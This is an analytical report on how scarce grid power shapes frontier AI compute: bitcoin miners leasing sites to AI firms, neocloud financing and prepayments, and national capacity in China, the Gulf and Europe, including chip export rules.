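On December 1, 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models. The lease covers about 200 MW of live grid capacity, and Hut 8 aims to finish the building work by the second quarter of 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026). That would be at most seven months after signing, whereas AEP Ohio's data-center applicants must wait until at least late 2031 just for electricity.

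In the same filing, Hut 8 disclosed a notice to remove about 200 MW of machines belonging to American Bitcoin, a mining company it hosts, apparently to make room. The amended hosting agreement provides for payments of up to about $461 million, probably to compensate American Bitcoin. If so, Hut 8 could pay up to about $2.3 million per megawatt to clear the space, two to three times what a mine costs to build.

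### AI rent against mining income

Giga Energy, a data-center developer, signed a ten-year lease worth about $1 billion in November 2026 for a 60 MW site in Hunt County, Texas, according to CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center*. The tenant is an unnamed AI cloud provider. If it uses the full 60 MW all the time:

60 MW × 8,760 hours × 10 years = 5.26 million MWh

$1 billion ÷ 5.26 million MWh ≈ $190 per MWh

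Giga's rent of $190 per MWh is about three and a half times the $54 that a typical mining machine earned in November, but the rent also pays for the building. At $8 to $15 million per megawatt, the site would cost $480 to $900 million, which works out to $91 to $171 per MWh. That leaves $19 to $99 per MWh before interest and upkeep, compared with about $4 for a miner who pays $50 for electricity.

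The comparison assumes that Giga's tenant pays for its own electricity. If Giga has to pay $50 per MWh out of the rent, the lease could lose money at the upper end of the cost range. Giga would still own the building after ten years, and it expects factory-made parts to cut construction time to less than eight months. BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center* reports that the campus is new, so the lease shows what an AI tenant pays for power and space but not what a conversion saves.

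AI hosting is clearly a more profitable use of scarce power than bitcoin mining, but less clearly a better use of capital. On CoinShares' figures, AI adds $1 million of yearly profit per megawatt but costs an extra $7 million to $14 million to build, a return of 7% to 14% on the extra spending. Miners that host AI need many years of reliable rent to justify that spending, which explains why they sign long leases and prefer tenants with strong credit.

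### The main leases

The rents in the table are calculated the same way as Giga's, by dividing contract value by the megawatt-hours that the capacity could use over the term. Some companies list IT power and others list grid capacity, so small differences mean little. Hut 8's River Bend terms come from Hut 8 (2025), the Beacon Point schedule from the company's third-quarter results (Hut 8, 2026), and Riot's terms from BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin gegen KI*. VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) identifies Anthropic as a TeraWulf tenant, and Better Data Center Project links Bitdeer's lease to Anthropic. A dash marks a missing figure.

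| Miner and site | Capacity | Tenant | Term and value | Rent per MWh | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | 590 MW planned | CoreWeave | 12 years, $10.2 billion | $164 | 485 MW billing in the third quarter of 2026 |
| IREN, Childress | Up to 200 MW | Microsoft | 5 years, $9.7 billion | $1,107, including chips | $200 million of AI revenue last quarter, all sites |
| Cipher, Barber Lake | 300 MW | Fluidstack | Several billion dollars | — | No revenue by March 2026 |
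| TeraWulf | — | Anthropic and others | $12.8 billion signed by March 2026 | — | 39 MW online by March 2026 |
| Hut 8, River Bend | 245 MW | Fluidstack | 15 years, $7.0 billion | $217 | First hall due in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point | 704 MW in two phases | Unnamed | First phase: 15 years, $9.8 billion | $212 | First halls due in the third quarter of 2027 and second quarter of 2028 |
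| Hut 8, December lease | About 200 MW | Unnamed frontier developer | 18 years, $7.2 billion | $228 | Due in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Riot, Corsicana | 910 MW | Unnamed AI company | 15 years, $28 billion | $234 | Newly signed |
| CleanSpark, Sandersville | 175 MW | Unnamed technology group | 20 years, $6.6 billion | $215 | From the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Bitdeer, Norway | — | Linked to Anthropic | $4.7 billion | — | — |
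| Galaxy | — | — | — | — | Contract announced by October 2025 |

Galaxy's entry comes from a CoinShares list of miners with AI contracts, published by ETF Trends. IREN's rent is much higher than the others' because Microsoft is renting working chips, while most of the other tenants lease a building and bring their own chips.

The capacities listed add up to about 3.3 GW, more than OpenAI operated at the end of 2025, but most of it does not exist yet. Core Scientific is the main exception. It earned $215.4 million in colocation revenue in the third quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). That is roughly $200 for each megawatt-hour the 485 MW could have used at full load, so at least one miner is already collecting rent at the level expected from the newer leases.

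Several of the biggest sites are new developments by mining companies, not converted mines. River Bend and Beacon Point are both new campuses, and River Bend's first hall is due about a year and a half after the lease. Even a former miner now has to buy connected power, and Hut 8 has agreed to buy two live sites in Texas with up to 230 MW.

A lack of money could delay the rest. Riot sold 20,264 bitcoin for about $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly to build data centers. At CleanSpark's cost per megawatt, building for the Corsicana lease alone would cost $9 to $11 billion. Lenders will supply that much only if they trust the tenant to pay, and at River Bend, Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent.

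A new AI developer can get power quickly from these sites only if it can outbid established companies and satisfy lenders. CleanSpark's unnamed tenant, which has a high credit rating, has also signed an exclusive letter of intent for CleanSpark's whole Texas portfolio of up to 885 MW, so no other company can negotiate for those sites while the talks last.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

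Mining and AI both favor companies that secure sites with power connections early. In both industries, a company that keeps the same machines falls behind as competitors expand, because mining difficulty rises and competitive AI models take more computing to train.

The price of electricity matters more to bitcoin miners than to AI developers, who care much more about whether they can get power at all, and how soon. All bitcoin are alike, so a miner can't charge more for a better one and survives only by keeping costs down. Electricity made up 59% to 74% of the cash cost per bitcoin at IREN, MARA and CleanSpark at the end of 2025. AI developers compete on the quality of their models, and customers will pay more for a better one. Electricity is also a small part of their costs. At $50 per MWh, electricity for a site with a gigawatt of IT power would cost about $530 million a year, compared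 with $3.8 billion for a 10% return on the site's $38 billion construction and chip cost. Doubling the electricity price would ruin most miners but add only about 12% to these AI costs.

Small firms can also survive more easily in mining than in frontier AI. A 10 MW mine earns as much per machine as a 500 MW mine if their costs per machine are equal, so small miners can stay in business wherever they find cheap power, but an AI developer with a hundredth of the computing needed for a frontier model doesn't get a hundredth of the frontier market. When miners leave, the mining difficulty falls and the remaining machines earn more bitcoin, whereas a rival's exit from AI doesn't make the next model cheaper to train. Scarce power could therefore leave far fewer firms in frontier AI than it did in mining, even though AI developers can pay much more for it.

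## Neoclouds and energy-first developers as new suppliers

Bitcoin miners happened to have power when AI companies came looking for it, whereas energy-first developers deliberately secure land and power before finding a tenant. Neoclouds rent out working AI chips, often in buildings they lease from other developers. Energy-first developers and neoclouds have both made it easier to enter the business of supplying computing by the gigawatt. Whether they also make it easier to become a frontier AI developer depends on who their customers are.

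### From a plot of land to rented chips

A neocloud such as CoreWeave first needs a site with power, which CoreWeave often leases. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, one lease for a New Jersey campus will run for 15 years once construction is complete, with rent based on the building cost. Landlords also want security, and at the end of March CoreWeave had $314 million in letters of credit (bank promises to pay if CoreWeave doesn't), mostly to support its leases.

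Next, a customer commits to a fixed amount of capacity for several years, usually under a take-or-pay contract. These commitments account for 98% of CoreWeave's revenue.

CoreWeave then borrows against the expected payments. In March 2026, one of its subsidiaries arranged a loan of up to $8.5 billion, which it can draw in stages until June 2027 to buy and install equipment. The lenders limit the amount according to the price of the equipment and the projected debt service coverage:

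coverage = (customer payments − running costs) ÷ (interest + loan repayments)

If this ratio falls below 1, the project can't pay its debts from its own income. The subsidiary must also keep about three months of upcoming costs and debt payments in reserve. If it defaults, the lenders can take its chips and other assets but have little claim on the rest of CoreWeave.

Once the chips are running, the customer's payments cover the loan, but the lease can last much longer than the customer's contract. In March, CoreWeave expected to earn 75% of its $98.8 billion in contracted revenue within four years and the rest within seven. It will need new customers, and probably new chips, to pay for the second half of a 15-year lease.

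### Why the tenant's credit matters

A data center's value as collateral depends mainly on the tenant's ability to pay. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, expected to borrow on good terms in 2025 because of "the creditworthiness of our largest customers", according to Techzine's *Nebius hits 355 percent growth and signs AI deal with Meta* (2025). Those customers included Microsoft and Meta.

The effective interest rate on CoreWeave's equipment loans has fallen from 15% on the oldest to 7% on the March 2026 loan. The company pays about 10% on its ordinary corporate notes. On $8.5 billion, the three-point difference between the notes and the newest loan comes to $255 million a year. Tenant credit doesn't explain all of the difference, because the loan is also secured by equipment and market interest rates change over time.

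A tenant with weak credit can ask a stronger company to guarantee its rent. At Hut 8's River Bend campus, Google guarantees the rent of about $467 million a year on the neocloud Fluidstack's 15-year lease. A bank lending to Hut 8 can therefore rely on Google's credit if Fluidstack stops paying. Google spends no cash as long as Fluidstack pays, but it takes on a large potential debt.

A guarantee therefore lets a small neocloud enter the market, but it also gives the guarantor influence over which neoclouds can expand. CoreWeave lists competitors with stronger credit ratings, or with highly rated partners, among the risks to its business. A start-up without a strong rating or such a partner may lose a site to Fluidstack even if it offers the same rent.

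Chipmakers also provide this kind of support. Under a $6.3 billion agreement, Nvidia will pay until April 2032 for CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't use, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. This could help smaller developers more than a guarantee for one tenant does, because CoreWeave can risk shorter contracts when Nvidia covers some of the unsold capacity. But $6.3 billion is less than 5% of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog of contracted revenue.

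Support from a chipmaker is also less reliable than it looks. If demand for AI computing collapsed, Nvidia would have to pay for unused capacity just as it lost chip sales.

### The leading suppliers

CoreWeave passed 1 GW of active power in the first quarter of 2026 and reached 1.5 GW in the second, the company reported in August (CoreWeave, 2026). Its contracted power grew by about 1.1 GW between March and September. Chief executive Michael Intrator says almost all of the company's power is either online or permitted (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026).

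Nebius has contracts for 4 GW of power and aims for 5 GW by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). These figures measure contracted electricity, not running computers. Nebius plans to bring more than 1 GW of capacity online each year from 2027, so it could take several years to use all the contracted power.

The table compares these companies with Crusoe, Nscale and Fluidstack, whose known deals only partly indicate their size. A dash marks a missing figure.

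| Supplier | Active power | Contracted power | Known large customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Over 1.7 GW, September 2026 | Over 4.6 GW | Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Nebius | — | 4 GW | Microsoft, Meta |
| Crusoe | 0.82 GW of IT power at Abilene (Epoch AI) | — | Oracle (for OpenAI), Microsoft |
| Nscale | — | — | Anthropic, $44.6 billion |
| Fluidstack | — | 0.55 GW leased from Hut 8 and Cipher | — |

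CoreWeave and Nebius together have about as much contracted power as OpenAI had secured in the United States by April. Companies that did not sell AI computing on this scale a few years ago have become major suppliers. But nearly all the customers in the last column are frontier developers or hyperscalers, and some of this capacity is also counted in those customers' own totals.

### Fermi America's search for a tenant

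Fermi America is an example of a developer with land and permits but no tenant. Former US energy secretary Rick Perry and financier Toby Neugebauer founded it in early 2025 to build Project Matador, a campus near Amarillo, Texas. By August 2026, it had planned about 17 GW, obtained permits for roughly 6 GW and invested more than $1.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did FRMI Stock Rise As Much As 35% After-Hours?*.

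In December 2025, a prospective tenant pulled out of an agreement to fund $150 million of construction, and Fermi's share price halved. The board removed Neugebauer as chief executive in April 2026, saying his outbursts had hurt the search for tenants. Because his behavior may have contributed to Fermi's difficulty finding tenants, the case does not clearly show whether power alone attracts customers.

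In August, the neocloud TensorWave agreed to lease 222 MW from Fermi for 15 years for about $6.5 billion. That is about $223 per MWh if TensorWave uses the full capacity around the clock, close to the rents that bitcoin miners get from AI tenants. Fermi expected "one of the global leaders in AI" to guarantee part of the lease, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fermi Finally Has Its First Customer With A Potential AI Leader Guarantor*.

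The guarantor was AMD, which sells TensorWave its chips and has invested in the company. Fermi had to push the closing deadline back from September 30 to October 31 to finish the guarantee, and it still needed project financing, according to Freedom Bunker's *NRC Backs Fermi’s Four Texas Reactors* (2026). The lease did not close by the new deadline either.

On November 12, Fermi ended the TensorWave lease and announced that a hyperscaler would prepay $200 million toward 600 MW, according to Fermi America's *Fermi Announces New Agreements with Investment-Grade Hyperscaler* (2026). The customer also agreed to $15 million of early construction work and was negotiating to buy $90 million of steel and other materials that Fermi had already secured. The Financial Times identified the customer as Amazon, which is expected to build its own data centers on the site.

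Amazon has not signed a lease. Fermi had $286.3 million in cash at the end of September against about $958 million of debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *FRMI Stock Clocks Best Day Ever After Report Names Amazon* (2026). The prepayment therefore gives it much-needed time. Fermi now targets first power for mid-2027. In late 2025 it was promising 1 GW by late 2026, but by September 30 it had put none of its own equipment into service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Returns To Fermi As Reactor Timelines Slip Further Away* (2026).

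The TensorWave lease may have failed for lack of financing or because Fermi preferred Amazon. Either way, the site nearly went to a neocloud and will probably go to a hyperscaler. TensorWave, which agreed in November to supply OpenAI with 457 MW, will have to house that capacity elsewhere.

### Buying a place in line

The Amazon deal also gives an idea of what a company will pay to secure a powered site. The $200 million prepayment is about $333,000 per megawatt, less than 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of $12 million per megawatt for a site without its chips. If Fermi credits the prepayment against future rent, Amazon's cost is even lower. The main risk is that Fermi can't deliver.

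Neoclouds are also buying into sites. In early 2026, CoreWeave committed up to $1.2 billion for stakes in two joint ventures that each hold a data-center project. It has also reported expanding its "powered land" in each of the last two quarters. Hut 8 has also agreed to buy two live sites in Texas. A newcomer trying to buy a site has to compete with companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars before a lease exists.

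Some utilities limit trade in power capacity. AEP Ohio's ban on transferring capacity at a profit discourages speculators, but it also gives a company with spare capacity less reason to transfer it to a newcomer.

### How much revenue comes from the top customers

CoreWeave discloses the share of its revenue that comes from each customer accounting for at least 10%, but does not name the customers. The table combines figures from its first-quarter filing with later ones from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

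| Quarter | Total revenue | Largest customer | Second | Third | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1,365 million | 67% | Under 10% | Under 10% | 33% |
| Q1 2026 | $2,078 million | 45% | 20% | Under 10% | 35% |
| Q2 2026 | $2,575 million | 36% | 26% | 10% | 28% |
| Q3 2026 | $3,661 million | 30% | 24% | Under 10% | 46% |

The last column includes every customer below 10%. Revenue from these customers rose from about $450 million to $1,684 million in a year, so CoreWeave depends much less on one customer than it did. Nebius's largest customer provided 33% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

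A less concentrated customer base at CoreWeave doesn't necessarily mean that more organizations can develop frontier AI. If Microsoft's share of a neocloud's revenue falls because Meta and OpenAI sign contracts, the neocloud is safer, but the leading developers still have the capacity. OpenAI committed up to $6.5 billion to CoreWeave in one 2025 order, and Meta committed up to $21 billion in March 2026. The combined maximum value of these two orders equals more than a quarter of CoreWeave's $99.4 billion backlog at the end of that month.

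CoreWeave (2026) announced in its first-quarter results that Anthropic had also signed a multi-year agreement. Only two customers reached 10% of revenue in the third quarter, so at least one of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic contributed less than that, and possibly nothing. Some of CoreWeave's hyperscale competitors are also its customers. The 46% of revenue from smaller accounts is therefore an upper limit on the share from customers outside the leading group.

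### What smaller developers have obtained

Smaller developers rent from neoclouds. CoreWeave's customers in 2026 include World Labs, Periodic Labs, the language-model companies Cohere and Mistral, the video-model company Runway, and the coding company Cognition. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization, expanded its use of CoreWeave in the third quarter. CoreWeave has not disclosed the size of these contracts, but its revenue sets a rough upper limit.

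CoreWeave averaged about 1.6 GW of active power in the third quarter. If every customer paid the same amount per megawatt, each customer that accounted for less than 10% of revenue used less than 160 MW, and all of these customers together used about 740 MW. That is less than half of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

With 160 MW of IT power, a developer could run newer Nvidia chips equivalent to about 190,000 H100s. That is nearly twice the capacity Colossus 1 had when it was the largest AI site in 2024, but only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has. The smaller companies can build useful models, including specialist ones, but their known capacity at CoreWeave would leave them well behind a frontier developer with a gigawatt.

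These limits apply to one supplier and to current use. A smaller developer might rent from several neoclouds or have a larger contract that hasn't started. CoreWeave also offers flexible reservations and spot capacity, which suit customers that can't commit for years. But only 2% of its revenue comes from sales not covered by customer commitments, equivalent to about 32 MW.

Large capacity for universities and governments is harder to find in this market. CoreWeave's backlog includes public-sector customers, according to Alpha Spread, but none of the customer wins CoreWeave highlighted in its three 2026 reports was a university or a government. The Texas Tech University System takes part in Project Matador as a landlord, on a 99-year lease.

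### The price of renting now

New customers also face higher prices. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Together, the increases compound to 37.5%. Intrator says the company could sell all its capacity immediately but is holding some back.

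Nebius's new contracts are worth more than $25 million a year per megawatt, or $25 billion per gigawatt. CoreWeave's total revenue is about $9.2 million a year per megawatt of active power. The gap partly reflects newer chips and shorter contracts at Nebius, and some of CoreWeave's active power may not be earning full revenue yet. Even so, a customer that signed before prices rose probably has a cost advantage over later customers until its contract expires, which is a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition.

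The demand for prepayment may matter even more. More than 90% of the contract value that Nebius signed in the third quarter included prepayments, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026). Those prepayments exceeded the related capital spending, including data-center construction and networking, according to CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026). In the previous quarter, prepayments covered 50% to 60% of that spending.

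Nebius expects comparable contracts to earn back their capital cost in 19 months. At $25 million a year, this implies a cost per megawatt of:

$25 million × 19 ÷ 12 ≈ $40 million

That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of $38 million per megawatt to build and equip a data center. A newcomer renting a gigawatt on these terms would therefore have to prepay at least $40 billion, about the cost of building and equipping its own site, but would not own the site or the chips afterward.

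Nebius's newest customers supply much of the capital themselves, whereas renting once let a developer use someone else's. Nebius expects prepayments of $17 to $20 billion in 2027, or 38% to 50% of its planned capital spending. These prepayments, together with loans backed by contracts with investment-grade customers (those that rating agencies consider relatively unlikely to default), should cover 75% to 85% of that spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh Eyes Pre-Tax Breakeven By 2027-End* (2026).

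Nebius's terms partly reflect a very tight market, so they could ease if supply catches up. CoreWeave also expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months. For now, a newcomer without cash or a rich backer can get little from the new suppliers.

The new suppliers still make the frontier more open than it would be if hyperscalers controlled all the capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic can rent from CoreWeave or Nscale as well as from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which gives them more bargaining power and makes it harder for any one supplier to cut them off. But the new suppliers have done more to help these two companies stay independent than to help a third company enter the frontier.

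### When a supplier is late or fails

Late delivery hurts both the supplier and the customer. CoreWeave may lose revenue and owe customers credits when service is unavailable. Under its March 2026 loan, it must also start repaying principal earlier for a site that misses its delivery deadline. If it drew the full $8.5 billion and repaid it evenly over the 57 months after June 2027, repayments would be about $150 million a month, plus interest. CoreWeave could have to start repaying a late site's share of the loan before the site's customer starts paying.

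Delays can happen even when power is available. In late 2025, a third-party developer fell behind on sites for CoreWeave. CoreWeave's management blamed slow construction of the building shells, not a lack of electricity. The company cut its 2025 capital-spending forecast to $12 to $14 billion and moved most of the reduction to early 2026.

Some of Nebius's leased capacity, including later stages of its New Jersey project, has slipped from 2026 to the first half of 2027, though the customer contracts remain in place. A hyperscaler can use its other data centers while it waits, but a start-up that planned to train its first large model at the delayed site may have nowhere else to train it.

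A supplier's failure would be more serious than a delay, and CoreWeave has limited capacity to absorb setbacks. It had about $46.9 billion of debt in November, and its third-quarter interest costs were $846 million, four times its operating income. Its large contracts make a sudden collapse less likely, but trouble at one major customer could quickly affect its other customers.

If a neocloud defaulted, its lenders could take over the chips and sell them, or keep the data center running for its customers. A tenant might then keep its capacity under a new owner, but a tenant that had prepaid could lose money if its contract ended. Larger companies would be well placed to buy the assets, much as Anthropic took over OnePWR's generator orders.

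Slower construction could also raise the value of the capacity that surviving suppliers already rent out, and a newcomer looking for its first gigawatt would then pay more. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, argued before the latest results that CoreWeave could benefit from political limits on new data centers, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026).

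## States and sovereign funds as holders of gigawatt supply

A government that controls the land, the utility and an investment fund can provide the grid connection, permits and financing that a private developer has to find separately. Its influence over frontier AI depends on how it uses these resources. It can host data centers for foreign companies, invest in developers and data centers abroad, or have a developer of its own that trains frontier models.

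### How large 30 GW is in each country

The table extends Epoch AI's comparison of national power supplies with the 30 GW that American AI data centers may need by late 2027. The average supplies are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages. The last row adds the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which used 173 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

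| Country | 30 GW as a share of average supply | Average supply | One 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 600 GW | 0.2% |
| China | 2.5% | 1,200 GW | 0.1% |
| Japan | 25% | 120 GW | 0.8% |
| France | 50% | 60 GW | 1.7% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 33 GW | 3% |
| UAE | 152% | 20 GW | 5% |

Epoch AI labels its percentages as shares of generation capacity, but it calculated them from the electricity each country generated in 2024. Capacity is much larger than average generation because most power plants run well below their maximum on average. American utility-scale plants have about 1,280 GW of capacity, and 30 GW is 2.3% of that. The 5% is also slightly low, since EIA's generation figure for 2025 averages 506 GW, which makes the American share 5.9%.

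A country can have one frontier developer with less than 30 GW. A single gigawatt site would take about 3% of Britain's average supply, and delivering that much to one place is difficult but possible. Average supply doesn't show how much electricity is spare or how soon it could reach a site.

### China has more power than chips

China has about 24 GW of working data centers and has announced or is building another 50 GW. The United States has 56 GW working. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) attributes these figures to SemiAnalysis. They appear to include ordinary data centers as well as AI ones.

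Much of the growth is in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with 117 GW of wind power and about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants. Data centers in the city of Ulanqab, where companies have committed to build about 15 GW, pay 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity (about $50 per MWh), less than half the industrial price in Beijing. New sites there typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States.

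Envision, a Chinese energy company, built the first 120 MW of an Ulanqab campus in under a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Envision wants its own wind farms to supply over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases. The farms have 420 MW of capacity and average 35% to 40% of that, or 147 to 168 MW. This is 61% to 70% of the 240 MW the two phases need, so the target is realistic, with batteries and the grid covering the rest.

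China is much stronger in power supply than in chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Ben Cottier calculated in a November 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that this is 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Horinger had about 18% of Colossus 2's power at the time, so Colossus 2 got roughly two and a half times as much computing per megawatt.

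Electricity doesn't seem to be holding Horinger back. Its substation can supply 304 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. In its estimate, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the site's racks are empty, because that is the average for the surrounding development zone.

Huawei can't easily make up the difference. It is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte:

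11 × 9 = 99

Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach only about 11%.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, is building a data center in Inner Mongolia that would eventually draw gigawatt-scale power. TechNode (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips, as fast as Huawei can make them. These would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents and draw about 280 MW, judging by Epoch AI's projection for a Horinger building with the same chips. DeepSeek intends to use the chips only to serve its models and has no current plans to train on them.

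Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has reportedly switched on a 1 GW site built entirely on Chinese chips, where it will train its own models. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report, which relies on an unnamed source. At Horinger's ratio, a full gigawatt of IT power would provide about 476,000 H100-equivalents, or about 41% of Colossus 2's capacity in Cottier's comparison. Using that much power would take more than 600,000 Huawei chips, so the site is probably far from full.

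Tencent has estimated that Chinese computing centers use less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). This doesn't fit a simple chip shortage, but many of the idle chips may be too old, or in centers too small, for demanding work. Rental prices for AI chips in China are rising, which suggests that useful chips are scarce.

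China had about 15% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and the United States about 75%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Those shares are based on where the machines are, so China's excludes American chips that Chinese companies have rented in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals. Suppliers need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

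The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,975 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s

That many H100s need only about 1.1 MW of IT power. American officials will review license applications case by case, so larger rentals remain possible, but a Chinese developer can no longer count on them.

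In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that China leads in energy, while the G7 and its partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. They rate the two sides as equal in AI models, where China is known for open-weight models that anyone can download. Despite its abundant power, China has less computing capacity than the United States, but the chip shortage has not shut its developers out.

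### The Gulf's planned and working capacity

The Gulf states have cheap energy, large investment funds and, since 2025, permission to buy some American chips. The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is supposed to reach 5 GW. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and others.

In August 2026, an executive at Khazna, which is building the site, said two 100 MW buildings were enclosed and their capacity would be delivered to customers by the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). In late October it was still unclear how far the work had progressed. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) puts the capacity due in 2026 at 500 MW, two and a half times the combined capacity of those buildings.

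In Saudi Arabia, the main company is Humain. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of it, and the state oil company Aramco bought the other 49% in November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain aims for 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

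The table compares these ambitions with what exists. The AMD and Cisco figures come from The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026), and the plan for xAI comes from Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). The projects may overlap, so adding the rows could count some capacity twice. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Project | Operating | Next stage | Full plan |
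|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | None confirmed by late October 2026 | 200 MW, due in 2026 | 1 GW |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | None confirmed by late October 2026 | Stargate UAE | 5 GW |
| Humain and DataVolt, Neom | None | 100 MW under construction | 360 MW in the first phase |
| Humain's latest Nvidia order | — | 14 MW, due in late 2026 | Up to 84 MW |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Running, size undisclosed | — | Up to 1 GW by 2030 |
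| Humain's site for xAI | — | — | 500 MW |

Humain's latest Nvidia order covers only about 5% of its 1.7 GW target for 2027, so the company will need many more chips and customers. It also does not always own the sites where it works. At Neom, DataVolt will own and operate the data center, and Nebius has a preliminary agreement to install its own Nvidia-based systems in up to 50 MW of the facility from late 2027.

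The UAE's main advantage is that state-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, so a favored data center doesn't have to compete in a queue like AEP Ohio's. These companies are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centers and combining 5.2 GW of solar panels with enough batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. Together, the two projects would supply less than half of the power for a 5 GW campus.

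Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April the Iranian military named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to four people cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials are also considering building some of them underground. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

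### Who may own and use American chips in the Gulf

The United States first approved chip exports for American companies' projects in the UAE, including those of Microsoft and Oracle. In November 2025 it let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they meet strict security and reporting requirements (NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). If a GB300 draws about as much power as the slightly older GB200, 35,000 of them would need around 75 MW, or 1.5% of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity.

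In July 2026, the US relaxed its rules for the UAE but kept a general license requirement for advanced AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists those that can receive chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, including their subsidiaries
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, for 270 days
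- other Emirati companies that win individual approval

Anthropic is not on the list. The 270-day period ends around April 2027, when G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. The November rule also sets a license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both need Washington's approval to fill their planned data centers with American chips, and the US can use that dependence to win concessions. Saudi Arabia's Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

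### Europe and other American allies

Many allied countries lack the Gulf's speed and have little computing capacity. In *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. They knew of no major AI chip sites operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. France and Australia have gigawatt-scale plans, but these will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier.

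The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories" program by June 2025. A year later, no construction had begun.

To find out what deters companies, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW data center in ten countries over 12 years. In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much different setbacks would reduce that value.

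| Setback for a 100 MW American site | Lost value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
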